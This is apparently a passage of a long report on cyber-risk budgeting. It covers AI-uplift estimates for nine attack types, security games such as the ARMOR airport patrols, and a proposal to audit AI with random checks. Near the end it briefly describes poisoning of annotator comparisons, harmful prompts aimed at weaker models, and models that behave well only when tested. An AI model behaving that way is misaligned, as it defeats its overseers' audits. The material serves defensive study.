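Ranking again after each purchase doesn't always find the best set. Suppose the budget covers two projects, and there are two possible attacks, each with an expected loss of $9m. One project saves $5m on each attack, while two others each stop a different attack completely. The first project ranks highest because it saves $10m, and adding either of the others brings the total to $14m. Buying the other two instead would save $18m. George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that if projects of equal cost overlap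 but never strengthen one another, choosing them one at a time in this way achieves at least 63% of the best possible saving.

A ranking may also put projects too low when they strengthen one another. For example, logs and an analyst to read them are each of little use without the other. Judged separately, both might come last on a list even if together they would be the best purchase available. Megas and colleagues recognise such links between whole focus areas, noting for example that AI-enabled defences work better when the AI systems are themselves secure, but a separate number for each outcome can't show these links.

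Cox is also concerned with savings that depend on the same uncertain assumption. Suppose two projects rely on the same new AI detector, which has a 50% chance of working. Each project saves $10m if the detector works and nothing if it doesn't. A third project uses a different technology and has an independent 50% chance of saving $9m. If the budget covers two projects, ranking by expected saving selects the two that share the detector, with an expected saving of $10m and a 50% chance of saving nothing. Replacing one of them with the third project lowers the expected saving to $9.5m but halves the chance of saving nothing to 25%. Many defenders would accept that trade, but ranking projects individually would not lead them to it.

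### When labels are good enough

The best reply to Cox is that labels don't require probabilities and an organisation can start using them the same day. NIST reports that participants at the January workshop emphasised the needs of smaller organisations and of those overwhelmed by adopting AI while keeping their ordinary security running. Without a rough list, such organisations may realistically have no plan at all.

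A proper analysis also uses money that could have bought protection. Suppose each dollar spent under the best possible plan saves $3, a plan based on priority labels saves 80% as much, and a study to find the best plan costs $30,000. An organisation with a $100,000 security budget would save $240,000 by following the labels, but $210,000 by paying for the study and spending the rest on protection. With $1m, it would save $2.4m using the labels and $2.91m using the study. The two options are equal at a budget of $150,000. The 80% is an assumption, but in general a small budget can justify a rough method that would be wasteful for a large one.

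Numerical estimates can be good enough to settle a comparison between new AI risks even if, as defenders of labels may argue, they are mostly guesses. In the matrix above, the fraud has the larger expected loss as long as its probability is above 0.58, so nobody needs to show that it is exactly 0.9. Using numbers instead of labels also lets other people see and dispute the assumptions.

An organisation can reasonably use priority labels to decide where to look first. They draw attention to outcomes it might have missed and can separate the clearly urgent from the clearly minor. They don't show how much to spend on an outcome, whether it is worth its cost, how to rank outcomes with the same label, or which purchases go together. To make these decisions, the organisation has to record the risks in a form that allows comparison. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology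 Risk* (Witte, 2026), a separate NIST draft, advises organisations to feed their registers of technology risks into the enterprise-wide risk profile, so that senior leaders can oversee the work and give it enough resources.

Much of what the profile recommends costs little. Listing which services depend on AI may take a few days of staff time, and debating exactly where to rank that task could take longer than doing it. An organisation can do such tasks in the order of their priority labels and save its analysis for expensive purchases, where it should estimate how much each one would add to existing protection.

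## Estimating where AI adds most to losses: nine cyberattack models

A defender who wants more than priority labels needs to know how much AI adds to the loss from each kind of attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates this for nine kinds of cyberattack. Many of the researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. They express each risk as expected loss in dollars per year and calculate how it changes when attackers have AI of a given ability. They call AI's contribution "uplift".

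### Six steps from an attack to an annual loss

The method has six steps:

1. Choose the attacks to model.
2. Break each attack down into factors that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate each factor for attackers who get no real help from AI. This is the baseline.
4. Choose indicators of AI ability, in this case scores on two tests of hacking skill.
5. Estimate how each factor changes as the scores rise.
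6. Combine the estimates into a range of annual losses.

For the first step, Murray and colleagues combined types of attacker, target and method. They favoured attacks that have been common, and dropped combinations that were unrealistic, nearly identical to others or unlikely to benefit from AI. The last column of the table shows how the expected loss changes with the best AI available in late 2025.

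| Attack | Attacker | Target | Change with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and invoice fraud | Lone amateur | Smaller firms, regional banks | Up, by the most |
| Data theft using bought passwords | One to three criminals | Smaller organisations with sensitive data | Up |
| Phishing for passwords to sell | One to three criminals | Smaller firms | Up |
| Flooding a service with traffic | Group of about ten | Banks, retailers, telecoms firms | Up |
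| Ransomware | Group of about ten | Firms with revenue of $10m–$50m | Up |
| Ransomware | Group of about ten | Firms with revenue of $250m–$1bn | Down |
| Sabotage | State-level team | Mid-sized electricity utility | Up |
| Sabotage | State-level team | Major electricity utility | Up |
| Espionage | Top state cyber unit | Defence contractor | Down |

The same formula applies to all nine:

annual loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability that every step succeeds × damage per success

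The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that groups attackers' methods under 14 aims, such as getting into a network or moving between its machines. Murray and colleagues include a step only if failure there would end the attack. They treat each step as either a success or a failure, although a real intruder may partly succeed, for example by copying only half the files.

### Ransomware against smaller firms, without AI

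The scenario published in most detail is a ransomware attack on a firm with 75 to 250 employees. A group of about ten criminals breaks in through an unpatched flaw in a public web application or device. The group copies the firm's data, encrypts its systems, and demands money to unlock the systems and to keep the data private.

Nobody publishes a count of such groups, so Murray and colleagues estimate the number. They assume that 700 "affiliates" rent ransomware from larger gangs, and that 200 of these are groups of about ten people. They then assume that 40% of the 200 attack firms of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through software flaws. This leaves about nine groups, which they round to 10.

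They estimated the number of attempts a group makes each year in three ways. Its working hours would allow about 150, records of past successes suggest 350, and the income it needs to stay together suggests 400. They settled on 200.

Nine steps have an uncertain outcome, with success probabilities between 50% and 90%. Multiplying these probabilities gives the attacker a 6.4% chance of completing the attack, which amounts to 128 successful attacks a year across all ten groups. Each successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery. About 30% of victims also pay a ransom, at an average of $550,000, which adds an average of $165,000 per successful attack. The baseline loss is therefore about $102m a year.

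Several of these inputs are close to guesses. The number of groups, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 40. As a check, Murray and colleagues scaled the ransom income up to all affiliates and got $600m a year, reasonably close to the $813m that the analysis firm Chainalysis reported for 2024. This supports the estimate of ransom income but is only weak evidence for the separate factors, because overestimating the attempts and underestimating the success rate would cancel out.

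### Linking test scores to attacks

The two tests of AI ability are Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. Cybench tasks can be ranked in difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench has no such measure, so Murray and colleagues had a language model rank its tasks and an expert check part of the ranking.

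Murray and colleagues paired each factor with one test. They used BountyBench for the estimates of breaking in and the number of attackers, and Cybench for those of moving between machines and the size of the ransom. The last pairing is weak because skill at cryptography puzzles has little to do with what a victim can afford, and they concede that ransom size may not depend much on what either test measures.

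A Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, holds the estimates together. Arrows run from each test score to the factors paired with it. Once a user enters the scores, the network supplies the corresponding range for every factor. With B for the relevant score, the probability of a successful attack is

P(step 1 | B) × P(step 2 | step 1 succeeded, B) × P(step 3 | step 2 succeeded, B) × …

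Each term assumes success at the step before, so the network can multiply them without treating the steps as unrelated.

The estimators imagine an AI that solves every task up to a certain difficulty, but real models solve some hard tasks and miss easier ones. The best agent in the published BountyBench results, OpenAI's Codex with the o3 model, found five flaws. Their difficulty ranks, counting from the easiest, were 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. Murray and colleagues treat the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, because the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105 and including the 15th would exceed 113. This rule is a convention, and it ignores that the agent solved one of the hardest tasks.

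### Asking experts and language models

Murray and colleagues asked 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate how AI affects the ransomware scenario, and nine took part. Each expert made 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at five levels of AI ability. Every estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. After the first round, skilled forecasters led an online discussion of the differences between the experts' estimates, and the experts then made all their estimates again.

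Some experts thought AI would bring in new attackers by doing the technical work for them. Others replied that the main barrier is getting accepted by a ransomware gang. They pointed out that one gang, LockBit, had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin from its affiliates. The experts also disagreed about whether an AI that is good at hacking would be any better at negotiating a ransom.

Running such a panel for one scenario costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks, according to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a follow-up essay from SaferAI. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different security specialists. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

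They also ran the language model on the ransomware scenario to compare it with the panel. Its probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound, so the experts expected a much larger increase in total loss than the model did, in some cases more than ten times its estimate. The model also sometimes predicted less uplift from a more capable AI, which makes no sense when the stronger AI can do everything the weaker one can.

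Lorenz and Fritz (2026) argue for using language models in this way in *Scalable Delphi*. The models have absorbed a great deal of technical writing, have shown some skill at forecasting, and are cheap enough to use for far more risks than human panels could cover. But similar answers from a model and a panel don't show that either is right, and a single comparison is weak evidence that the model's estimates are reliable for the other eight scenarios.

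### Combining the estimates by simulation

Murray and colleagues combine the estimates using Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, the computer picks one estimator, draws a random value for each factor from that estimator's range, and multiplies the values. The ransomware scenario uses 100,000 runs, and the results form a distribution of possible annual losses. Because each run uses only one estimator, the answers of someone who is pessimistic about every factor stay together.

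Simulation matters because the ranges are lopsided. For quantities, the method uses a curve whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the number of groups could be anywhere from 1 to 40 and is most likely 10, the mean is 13.5. A planner who used only the most likely value would underestimate the average loss.

The next table gives the most likely values for the ransomware scenario. The figures with AI come from the language model, not the human panel. "Tests solved" means the AI can do even the hardest tasks chosen from Cybench and BountyBench.

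| Factor | No AI | AI of late 2025 | Tests solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Breaking in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Moving to other machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Encrypting the systems | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Victims who pay | 30% | 34% | 30% |
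| Ransom, if paid | $550,000 | $627,000 | $625,000 |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

With the AI of late 2025, no factor rises by more than about a fifth, but the small increases compound. If the four remaining steps stay at their baseline values, the annual loss is about $246m, 2.4 times the baseline. With an AI that solves the tests, it is about $555m.

That multiplication ignores the uncertainty. In the simulation, the most likely loss is $103m with the AI of late 2025 (90% range $9m to $1.7bn) and $196m with the tests solved (90% range $30m to $2.9bn). The $103m can't be compared with the baseline of $102m, because the first is the peak of a very lopsided distribution and the second is a simple product of best guesses. Their closeness therefore doesn't mean that AI adds nothing.

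### Results across the nine scenarios

The AI of late 2025 raises the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. The loss rises most for phishing by amateurs, because the language model estimated that AI already helps with researching victims and writing personalised emails. Murray and colleagues chose scenarios in which they expected AI to help, which makes the count of seven less surprising.

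The two decreases, in espionage and in ransomware against large firms, are also doubtful. The language model's written rationale was that current AI tools could slow down or mislead skilled attackers. But its ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. Cutting off the high end of a range lowers its average even if the best guess stays the same, so part of the decrease probably comes from the method.

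No single factor drives the increase in losses across all scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker is never the largest contributor, partly because more attempts raise the risk of getting caught. Among the attack stages, AI helps most with running malicious code, causing the final damage and breaking in. It also helps notably with moving between machines and gaining administrator rights, but the order of the stages varies greatly between scenarios.

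The paired scenarios test whether AI lets attackers take on larger targets. There is little sign of this for ransomware, where more groups attack small firms but the number attacking large ones barely changes. CSIS likewise expects that small and medium-sized firms may suffer most within the United States. The results for electricity utilities are mixed, because more attackers target large ones but successful attacks rise faster at small ones.

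### Using Shapley values to choose a stage to strengthen

When several factors rise together, it isn't obvious how much of the extra loss each one caused. Suppose 10 attackers each make 100 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1m. The annual loss is $50m. AI then doubles the number of attackers and raises the success rate to 7.5%, so the loss rises to $150m. If the increase in attackers is counted first, it adds $50m and the higher success rate adds the other $50m. If the success rate is counted first, it adds only $25m and the extra attackers add $75m.

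The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. Here it assigns $62.5m to the attackers and $37.5m to the success rate. Murray and colleagues apply it to the logarithm of the loss, which turns multiplication into addition and makes the order irrelevant. Each factor's contribution is then simply

ln(value with AI / value without AI)

They divide this by the sum of all the contributions, ignoring minus signs, to get a percentage. In the example, the attackers account for 63% of the increase and the success rate for 37%.

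The same calculation works for the ransomware scenario. Murray and colleagues use average values, but the most likely values in the table above are enough to show the method. With the AI of late 2025, the higher chance of success accounts for 57% of the increase and the larger number of groups for 21%. The contribution from the chance of success breaks down by stage as follows.

| Stage | Share of the increase in success | Annual saving if a defence cancels AI's help |
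|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 41% | $45m |
| Breaking in | 20% | $23m |
| Gaining administrator rights | 17% | $19m |
| Moving to other machines | 16% | $18m |
| Encrypting the systems | 6% | $7m |

A government agency helping these firms might therefore start with defences against malicious code, such as software that lets only approved programs run. But the percentages show where AI helps attackers most, which isn't always where a dollar prevents the most loss. Because the models multiply the stages' success rates together, cutting any one of them by a quarter cuts the whole loss by a quarter, whether or not AI has made that stage easier.

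Suppose the agency has $20m. Spending it on program controls would lower the success rate for malicious code from 61% to 46% and save about $60m a year. Spending it on helping firms divide their networks into separate segments would lower the success rate for moving between machines from 70% to 42% and save about $98m a year. The second option is better, although AI adds much less to losses at that stage. Shapley values are therefore more useful for finding existing defences that AI has weakened than for ranking purchases.

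The ranking of stages also depends on who made the estimates. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* reports that, for the same scenario, the human panel attributed most of the increase in success to gaining administrator rights, while the language model's estimates ranked malicious code first. Until someone resolves this difference, an agency should prefer measures that look worthwhile under both sets of estimates.

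*Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* also measures where attackers are most likely to fail. Breaking in is the second-largest obstacle for attackers with no AI and for those with the AI of late 2025, but it becomes a smaller one once AI can solve the tests. Gaining administrator rights and moving between machines then become relatively harder. If this is right, firms that rely mainly on keeping intruders out should shift some money towards containing them.

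### Weaknesses of the estimates

The most serious omission is the defenders' response. The models hold defences fixed while attackers improve, on the grounds that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster. They also leave out displacement, in which attacks shift to targets that remain unprotected. A reader of the SaferAI essay objected that attacks could soar if they became very profitable, and that heavy losses would lead firms to defend themselves better. SaferAI's researchers agreed that using static models is probably the biggest drawback for now.

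The same reader suggested asking experts directly for the total annual loss, since they could then take such reactions into account. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* takes roughly this approach to biology. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain abilities. SaferAI's researchers answered that experts find narrow questions easier and a single total doesn't show which part of an attack to defend against. They would like to try both approaches and use the direct estimates to correct the detailed ones.

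The experts' estimates differed widely, especially for quantities and for the most capable AI. An expert whose estimate is far from the group's should arguably give a wider range, but some of the nine experts did this consistently and others hardly at all. One expert put a factor that AI was supposed to raise at a third of its baseline value.

The models also assume that attackers have full use of the AI's abilities, either by getting around its safeguards or by altering an open-weight model. Murray and colleagues say the formula could include the probability of getting such access as a further factor, but they left it out because determined attackers could still get past the safeguards on leading models.

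Nobody has yet checked the models against real incidents. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, though they consider the results useful for comparing and prioritising risks. Comparisons also need care, because curve-fitting alone can shift a stage's estimated success rate by several percentage points, as much as AI appears to at some other stages. For example, the baseline success rate was already 85% for both the attackers' search for valuable data and their removal of it from the network, so nobody estimated AI's effect on these two stages. After the simulation, the most likely value is 81% for the search and 91% for the removal.

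SaferAI defends publishing uncertain numbers with an example from nuclear safety. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first systematic estimate of reactor accident probabilities. Critics attacked the figures, and the commission partly rejected them in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators had focused on. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island began with such events.

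### Newer AI and later models

In these results, "current" AI means AI as of October 2025, represented by Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Cybench and the older o3 model on BountyBench. Models have improved so much since then that the estimates for an AI that solves every task in both tests are probably a better guide to late 2026. Even those estimates may be too low, because such an AI can keep improving without its score changing. SaferAI plans to add other evidence, including trials on simulated networks and records of real incidents.

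GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, published further risk models in 2026. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, estimate the yearly cost of all cybercrime and the uplift that would add $1bn or $10bn to it. According to GovAI's summary of that work, *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, existing estimates of the total vary widely, which affects how alarming a given increase looks. An extra $10bn would be a 10% rise if cybercrime costs $100bn a year, but only 1% if it costs $1tn.

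*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) models attacks by worms, which aren't among SaferAI's nine models. A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. The precedents are WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms that destroyed data in 2017. The main obstacle for attackers is finding a flaw in widely used software that lets a worm take control of each machine and spread without any action by users. GovAI reports that if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to exploit such flaws, the extra damage would plausibly run to billions of dollars a year.

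When security experts and skilled forecasters in a small survey assumed this ability was widely available, their median probability of at least one worm causing $10bn or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median expected damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars, far more than the losses in SaferAI's ransomware scenario for smaller firms.

GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page also lists a study by Matthew van der Merwe of an attack on the US power grid that would leave around 100 million people without electricity for about a week. Such an attack would be roughly 10,000 times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a grid so far. SaferAI's two sabotage scenarios are much smaller, and the larger cuts off about a million customers. A defender who ranked only the nine scenarios would miss both the worm and the national blackout. Murray and colleagues recommend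 modelling rare, extreme losses separately, because experts find it hard to allow for them when estimating an average.

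## Protecting targets from an attacker who adapts: airport patrols and AI audits

The nine attack models assume that attackers keep the same targets, however well a defender protects any one of them. Police at Los Angeles International Airport have had to plan for attackers who watch the defences before choosing a target. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) describes ARMOR, the program the police adopted for this purpose. From August 2007 ARMOR scheduled vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport, and from November it also assigned dog patrols to the terminals.

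The police had too few officers to cover every road and terminal. They had alternated their checkpoints, so that one open today would be closed tomorrow, and anyone who watched for a few days could learn the pattern. A random schedule has no pattern to learn, but people are bad at making one by hand. Treating all roads alike would also waste effort, because some lead to more valuable targets than others. ARMOR therefore assigns each combination of checkpoints its own probability and uses those probabilities to draw the schedule at random. If there are two checkpoints and three roads, and the third road matters least, it might pick the first two roads 70% of the time and each of the other pairs 15% of the time.

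To calculate these probabilities, the program needs numbers for the damage an attack by each road would do, the attacker's gain, and the chance that a checkpoint would catch the attacker, which is lower in heavy traffic. It also needs a guess about who the attacker is, such as a 20% chance of a well-financed group and an 80% chance of an amateur. Officers with intelligence about a particular road can force or forbid a checkpoint there, and the program warns them when this would make the checkpoints too predictable.

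Pita and colleagues compared ARMOR with schedules that gave every option the same probability. On one Friday, ARMOR scored 1.37 with three dog teams, while equal probabilities scored −1.47 with six. The scores are calculated from the same payoffs that ARMOR maximises, so it could not have scored lower with the same number of teams. Its higher score with half as many teams is more informative, but only as reliable as the payoffs. Varying the assumed share of one type of attacker between 10% and 90% hardly changed the schedule, which is reassuring because that share is a guess.

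The evidence from the airport itself is weaker. The police used one checkpoint about 5% of the time in one week and 24% in another, so the schedule varied, but this doesn't show that it made anyone safer. They also made several arrests at checkpoints ARMOR had scheduled, typically of people trying to bring in weapons by car. Pita and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a controlled experiment, so the arrests may not have been due to ARMOR.

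### Two targets and one guard

ARMOR solves a Stackelberg security game, in which a defender with limited resources commits to a plan, and an attacker observes the plan and then chooses a target. The plan may be random, in which case the attacker knows the probabilities but not the result of each day's draw.

Suppose a successful attack would cost $10m at target A and $6m at target B. There is one guard, who stops any attack on the target where he is standing, and the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible. If the guard spends a share p of his time at A, the expected loss is 10(1 − p) from an attack on A and 6p from an attack on B, in millions of dollars. The attacker will choose whichever is larger, so the defender does best by making them equal:

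10(1 − p) = 6p, which gives p = 10/16 = 0.625

The guard should be at A 62.5% of the time and at B 37.5% of the time, in an order nobody can predict. The expected loss is then $3.75m wherever the attacker strikes.

| Plan | Loss if A is the target | Loss if B is the target | Attacker chooses | Chance chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always at A | $0 | $6m | $6m | $3m |
| 62.5% at A, 37.5% at B | $3.75m | $3.75m | $3.75m | $3.75m |
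| Half the time at each | $5m | $3m | $5m | $4m |
| Always at B | $10m | $0 | $10m | $5m |

The last column replaces the attacker with an accident, such as a fire, that is equally likely to strike either target. The best plan is now to keep the guard at A all the time. This leaves B exposed, but that doesn't make a fire at B more likely.

### Chance and strategic risks

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, find the same contrast in a more general model. When the uncertainty comes from chance, the defender should concentrate money on the sites where it has the most effect, but when it comes from an adversary, the defender should spread the money to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites. They also find that neither plan matches the common practice of dividing money proportionally.

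In the example above, the best plan against the attacker happens to divide the guard's time in proportion to the two losses. Adding a third target, C, where an attack would cost $2m, changes this. Proportional guarding would put the guard at A 56% of the time, at B 33% and at C 11%, and an attack on A would then have an expected loss of $4.44m. The defender does better by ignoring C and keeping the original plan, because the attacker can already expect to do $3.75m of damage at A or B, more than the $2m from attacking C unguarded.

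Many defenders face both kinds of risk at once. Powell's *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (2007) covers this case and gives the example of public health, where a disease may come from a terrorist or from nature. Shan and Zhuang's *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers* (2013) relaxes the assumption that attackers are always strategic.

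With targets A and B, the guard should divide his time as before if attackers cause more than 25% of harmful events and accidents cause the rest. If attackers cause less than 25%, he should stay at A. The defender therefore needs only enough evidence to tell whether the share of deliberate events is above or below 25%, not a precise estimate of it.

### Leaving targets undefended

Unlike the defenders discussed so far, the defender in *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) doesn't know exactly what the attacker wants, only a probability distribution for how much the attacker values each target. The attacker sees the defences and then strikes one target. As in the Gordon–Loeb model, protection has diminishing returns and is never perfect. Bier (2005) explains the policy implications in an earlier paper with the same title.

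Even with this uncertainty, the best plan may leave a target unprotected. This is most likely when the budget is small and the targets differ widely in value. A larger budget can make that target worth protecting. In the example with three targets, the best plan with a second guard would protect C about 35% of the time.

Bier criticises US security grants on these grounds. Congress had guaranteed every state 0.75% of the money for terrorism preparedness, regardless of its risk. An official in a rural county in Washington state complained about getting equipment that the county wouldn't use and that Seattle needed more.

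Protecting an unlikely target can be worse than wasting the money, because it can divert attacks to more valuable targets. There is historical evidence of such displacement. As governments improved the protection of official and military sites, terrorists attacked businesses and private individuals more often. Bier imagines a technology that makes buildings invulnerable but is so expensive that only the owners of buildings with more than 100 storeys install it. If attackers then choose buildings with 99 storeys, the owners of the tallest buildings are safer but society gains very little.

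A target can even be too secure. Suppose a successful attack would cost a company $10m at its main data centre but only $2m at its test site. Attacks on the data centre succeed half the time, and the company can't lower that rate. The attacker values both targets equally, so it chooses the one where success is more likely. If attacks on the test site succeed 40% of the time, the attacker chooses the data centre, and the expected loss is $5m. If they succeed 60% of the time, the attacker chooses the test site, and the expected loss is $1.2m. The company would be better off with weaker protection at the test site, even if stronger protection were free.

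This works only if one defender is responsible for both places. Suppose instead that an attacker will strike the easier of two firms, and that a successful attack would cost either firm $10m. For $2m, each firm can buy a system that lowers the attacker's chance of success from 100% to 90%. If only one firm buys it, the attacker will strike the other, so each firm is better off buying whatever the other does. Both therefore buy, and together they spend $4m to reduce their combined expected loss from $10m to $9m.

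Bier and colleagues find this kind of overspending whenever separate defenders ignore the risk they push onto each other. The Gordon–Loeb model has the opposite problem: firms spend too little because outsiders bear some of the losses. Which problem is worse depends on the measure. A lock on one firm's door may send a burglar next door, but antivirus software also protects the computers the virus would have reached next. A regulator who sets a minimum level of security spending should encourage measures that protect others too, since requiring every firm to buy the kind that diverts attacks could increase the overspending.

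Protecting a large number of similar targets is a harder problem. Suppose an attack is certain to come and would cost $10m whichever target it hits, but the defender cannot tell which one that will be. Protection costs $100,000 per target and halves the chance that an attack succeeds. Protecting every target saves $5m however many there are, so it is worth the cost only if there are fewer than 50. With 500 targets, the defender would pay $50m to save $5m.

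A defender in this position can look for intelligence that narrows the list, or make attacks harder to carry out. Another option Powell considers is spending on borders, intelligence and counterterrorism, which protects every site when it works. It also doesn't push attacks from one site to another.

The effect of raising the attacker's costs on the defence budget depends on how expensive attacking already is. When attacking is cheap, a small increase in its cost makes protection more valuable, because protection can then deter some attackers altogether. When attacking is already expensive, a further increase makes protection less valuable, because few attacks will come. Bier compares this to countries spending less on defence against each other as they become closer allies.

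### Announcing defences or hiding them

In Bier and colleagues' model, the defender does better by announcing defences than by keeping them secret. A defender who announces can always choose the plan that would have been best in secret, and may have the option of one that steers the attacker to a target where an attack would do less harm.

The two-target example shows how much the defender can gain by announcing the plan. Suppose the defender would still lose $10m at A and $6m at B, but the attacker values A at 10 and B at 12, perhaps because B is more famous. If the plan is secret and each side correctly anticipates the other's reasoning, the defender's expected loss is $3.75m. If the defender announces that the guard will be at A 46% of the time, the attacker expects to gain 5.40 by attacking A and 5.52 by attacking B, so it attacks B. The defender's expected loss falls to $2.76m.

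Defenders sometimes benefit from keeping their defences secret. Some defences can't be divided into small amounts. An air marshal is either on a flight or not, so revealing which flights have one would show attackers which flights to choose. The defender can still publish each flight's chance of having a marshal while keeping the actual assignments secret. Secrecy also helps when attackers don't know which targets are valuable, as with honeypots, which are decoy computers that look as if they contain important data. Some hackers prefer well-defended systems for the challenge, so announcing strong defences may attract them. A defender who has protected the wrong targets also has good reason not to reveal it.

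Spending more on the most vulnerable site reduces the damage an attack there would do, but it may also show the attacker where to strike. *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007) examines this trade-off when the defender knows which site is most vulnerable and the attacker doesn't. If an extra dollar does no more good at vulnerable sites than at others, secrecy generally matters more than the extra protection, and the defender should spend as if all the sites were equally vulnerable. If vulnerable sites are easier to improve, it may be worth protecting them openly.

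These results suggest different disclosure rules for different parts of a security programme. A company can publicise that it checks contractors at random, which may deter some of them, without listing the systems on which it has just tripled its spending.

### Auditing AI as a security game

Milind Tambe, one of the researchers behind ARMOR, has since co-written a proposal to use the same approach for AI. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, February 2026) applies security games to the training data, evaluation and deployment of AI models. Tambe and his co-authors note that the US Coast Guard and Federal Air Marshals have also used security games, and credit the method with saving the US government more than $100m.

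Attackers can deliberately corrupt a model's training data. Developers often pay many annotators to compare a model's answers, then train the model to prefer the answers the annotators liked. Kim and colleagues cite research in which corrupting 1–5% of these comparisons noticeably changed a model's behaviour. An auditor can't recheck every comparison, and attackers who learn which annotators or examples the auditor tends to check can avoid them. Kim and colleagues therefore propose random audits that concentrate on the data with the most influence on the model.

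If an annotator submits 100 corrupted answers and the auditor rechecks a random 2% of all answers, the auditor has an 87% chance of rechecking at least one corrupted answer. But corrupted answers can look harmless. If the auditor recognises only one in five of the corrupted answers it rechecks, the chance of catching the annotator falls to 33%. In that case, spending on better reviewers may help more than spending on more checks.

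In evaluation, the targets are the fields where people use the model, such as medicine, law and programming. The defender has a limited number of human experts and weaker AI models to look for dangerous behaviour. Errors may be more common in programming but more harmful in medicine. Solving the game gives the amount of effort to spend on each field, and the reviewers then test the model there with methods such as red-teaming, in which they try to provoke harmful behaviour. The proposal covers where to look for faults, and a separate investment game covers how to divide money between testing and repair.

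When deploying AI, the defender must decide which of several models, differing in cost and reliability, to use for each task. A company might reserve its most reliable model for sensitive data and use a cheaper one for routine questions. Attackers can then aim harmful prompts at the tasks the less reliable model handles, just as they might choose an unguarded airport terminal.

All of this is still a proposal. Kim and colleagues report no trial of it and give no worked schedule for an AI audit. The main obstacle is the payoffs, which are much harder to estimate than those at an airport:

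| Decision | What nobody can yet estimate well |
|---|---|
| Which training data to check | How much a corrupted example changes the model's later behaviour, especially when annotators collude |
| Which fields to evaluate | The probability and cost of rare, very harmful failures, and how good each type of reviewer is at finding them |
| Which model to give each task | How often each model fails at each task, which changes as models and attackers change |

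Mistakes in these numbers can be expensive. Suppose an auditor believes that an undetected flaw would cost $10m in medicine and $6m in programming, and divides one reviewer's time as in the two-target example. If the loss in medicine is really $20m, an attacker who knows this can expect to do $7.5m of damage. With the right estimate, the auditor would have spent 77% of the time on medicine and limited the expected loss to about $4.6m.

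The auditor also has to decide whether to treat failures as strategic. Kim and colleagues suggest that the adversary in the game could represent either an attacker or the worst failure that might happen. This assumption is cautious, but in the two-target example, a defender who plans for an attacker when the failures are accidents loses $3.75m on average instead of $3m. An auditor should therefore separate strategic failures from accidental ones where possible. Corrupted training data and harmful prompts often come from people who adapt, while many wrong answers to honest questions are accidents.

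Some cases fall in between. Kim and colleagues note that some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. If a model behaves well only under test, its failures will be concentrated where auditors aren't looking, even if no outsider is attacking it. An auditor who suspects this should plan as if facing an attacker and keep checking the model after release.

### How people and language models allocate defences

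Two experiments from 2026 show how well people and AI systems make such choices without a program like ARMOR. Both use attack graphs, which are diagrams of the points an attacker can reach in a network and the steps between them.

Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026), in *Bounded Reasoning*, recruited people who worked in software and IT services to defend a simulated cloud system with six nodes, each holding a different amount of data. Eighty people completed all 40 rounds. In each round, the player chose one node to defend and an AI attacker chose one to attack. The attacker succeeded only if it chose an undefended node. Half the players saw the payoffs and the result of each round. The other half also saw forecasts of the attacker's likely moves through the network, calculated from a model of the attacker.

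The forecasts made no clear difference. Players with forecasts protected 85.9% of the data on average, compared with 85.3% for those without, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.6 to 1.9 percentage points. The experiment was too small to detect a modest benefit reliably, and players chose their own group by accepting one of two job listings.

The score is also hard to interpret because the attacker could take at most one node per round. If all six nodes had held the same amount of data, even a player who picked at random would have protected about 86% of it on average. Success in the early rounds also meant something different from success in the late rounds, because the attacker moved at random about 66% of the time in the first ten rounds but only 8% in the last ten. In the last ten, the human players scored slightly higher on average than two automated defenders,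 but the scores overlapped widely, and Aref and colleagues treat the comparison as descriptive.

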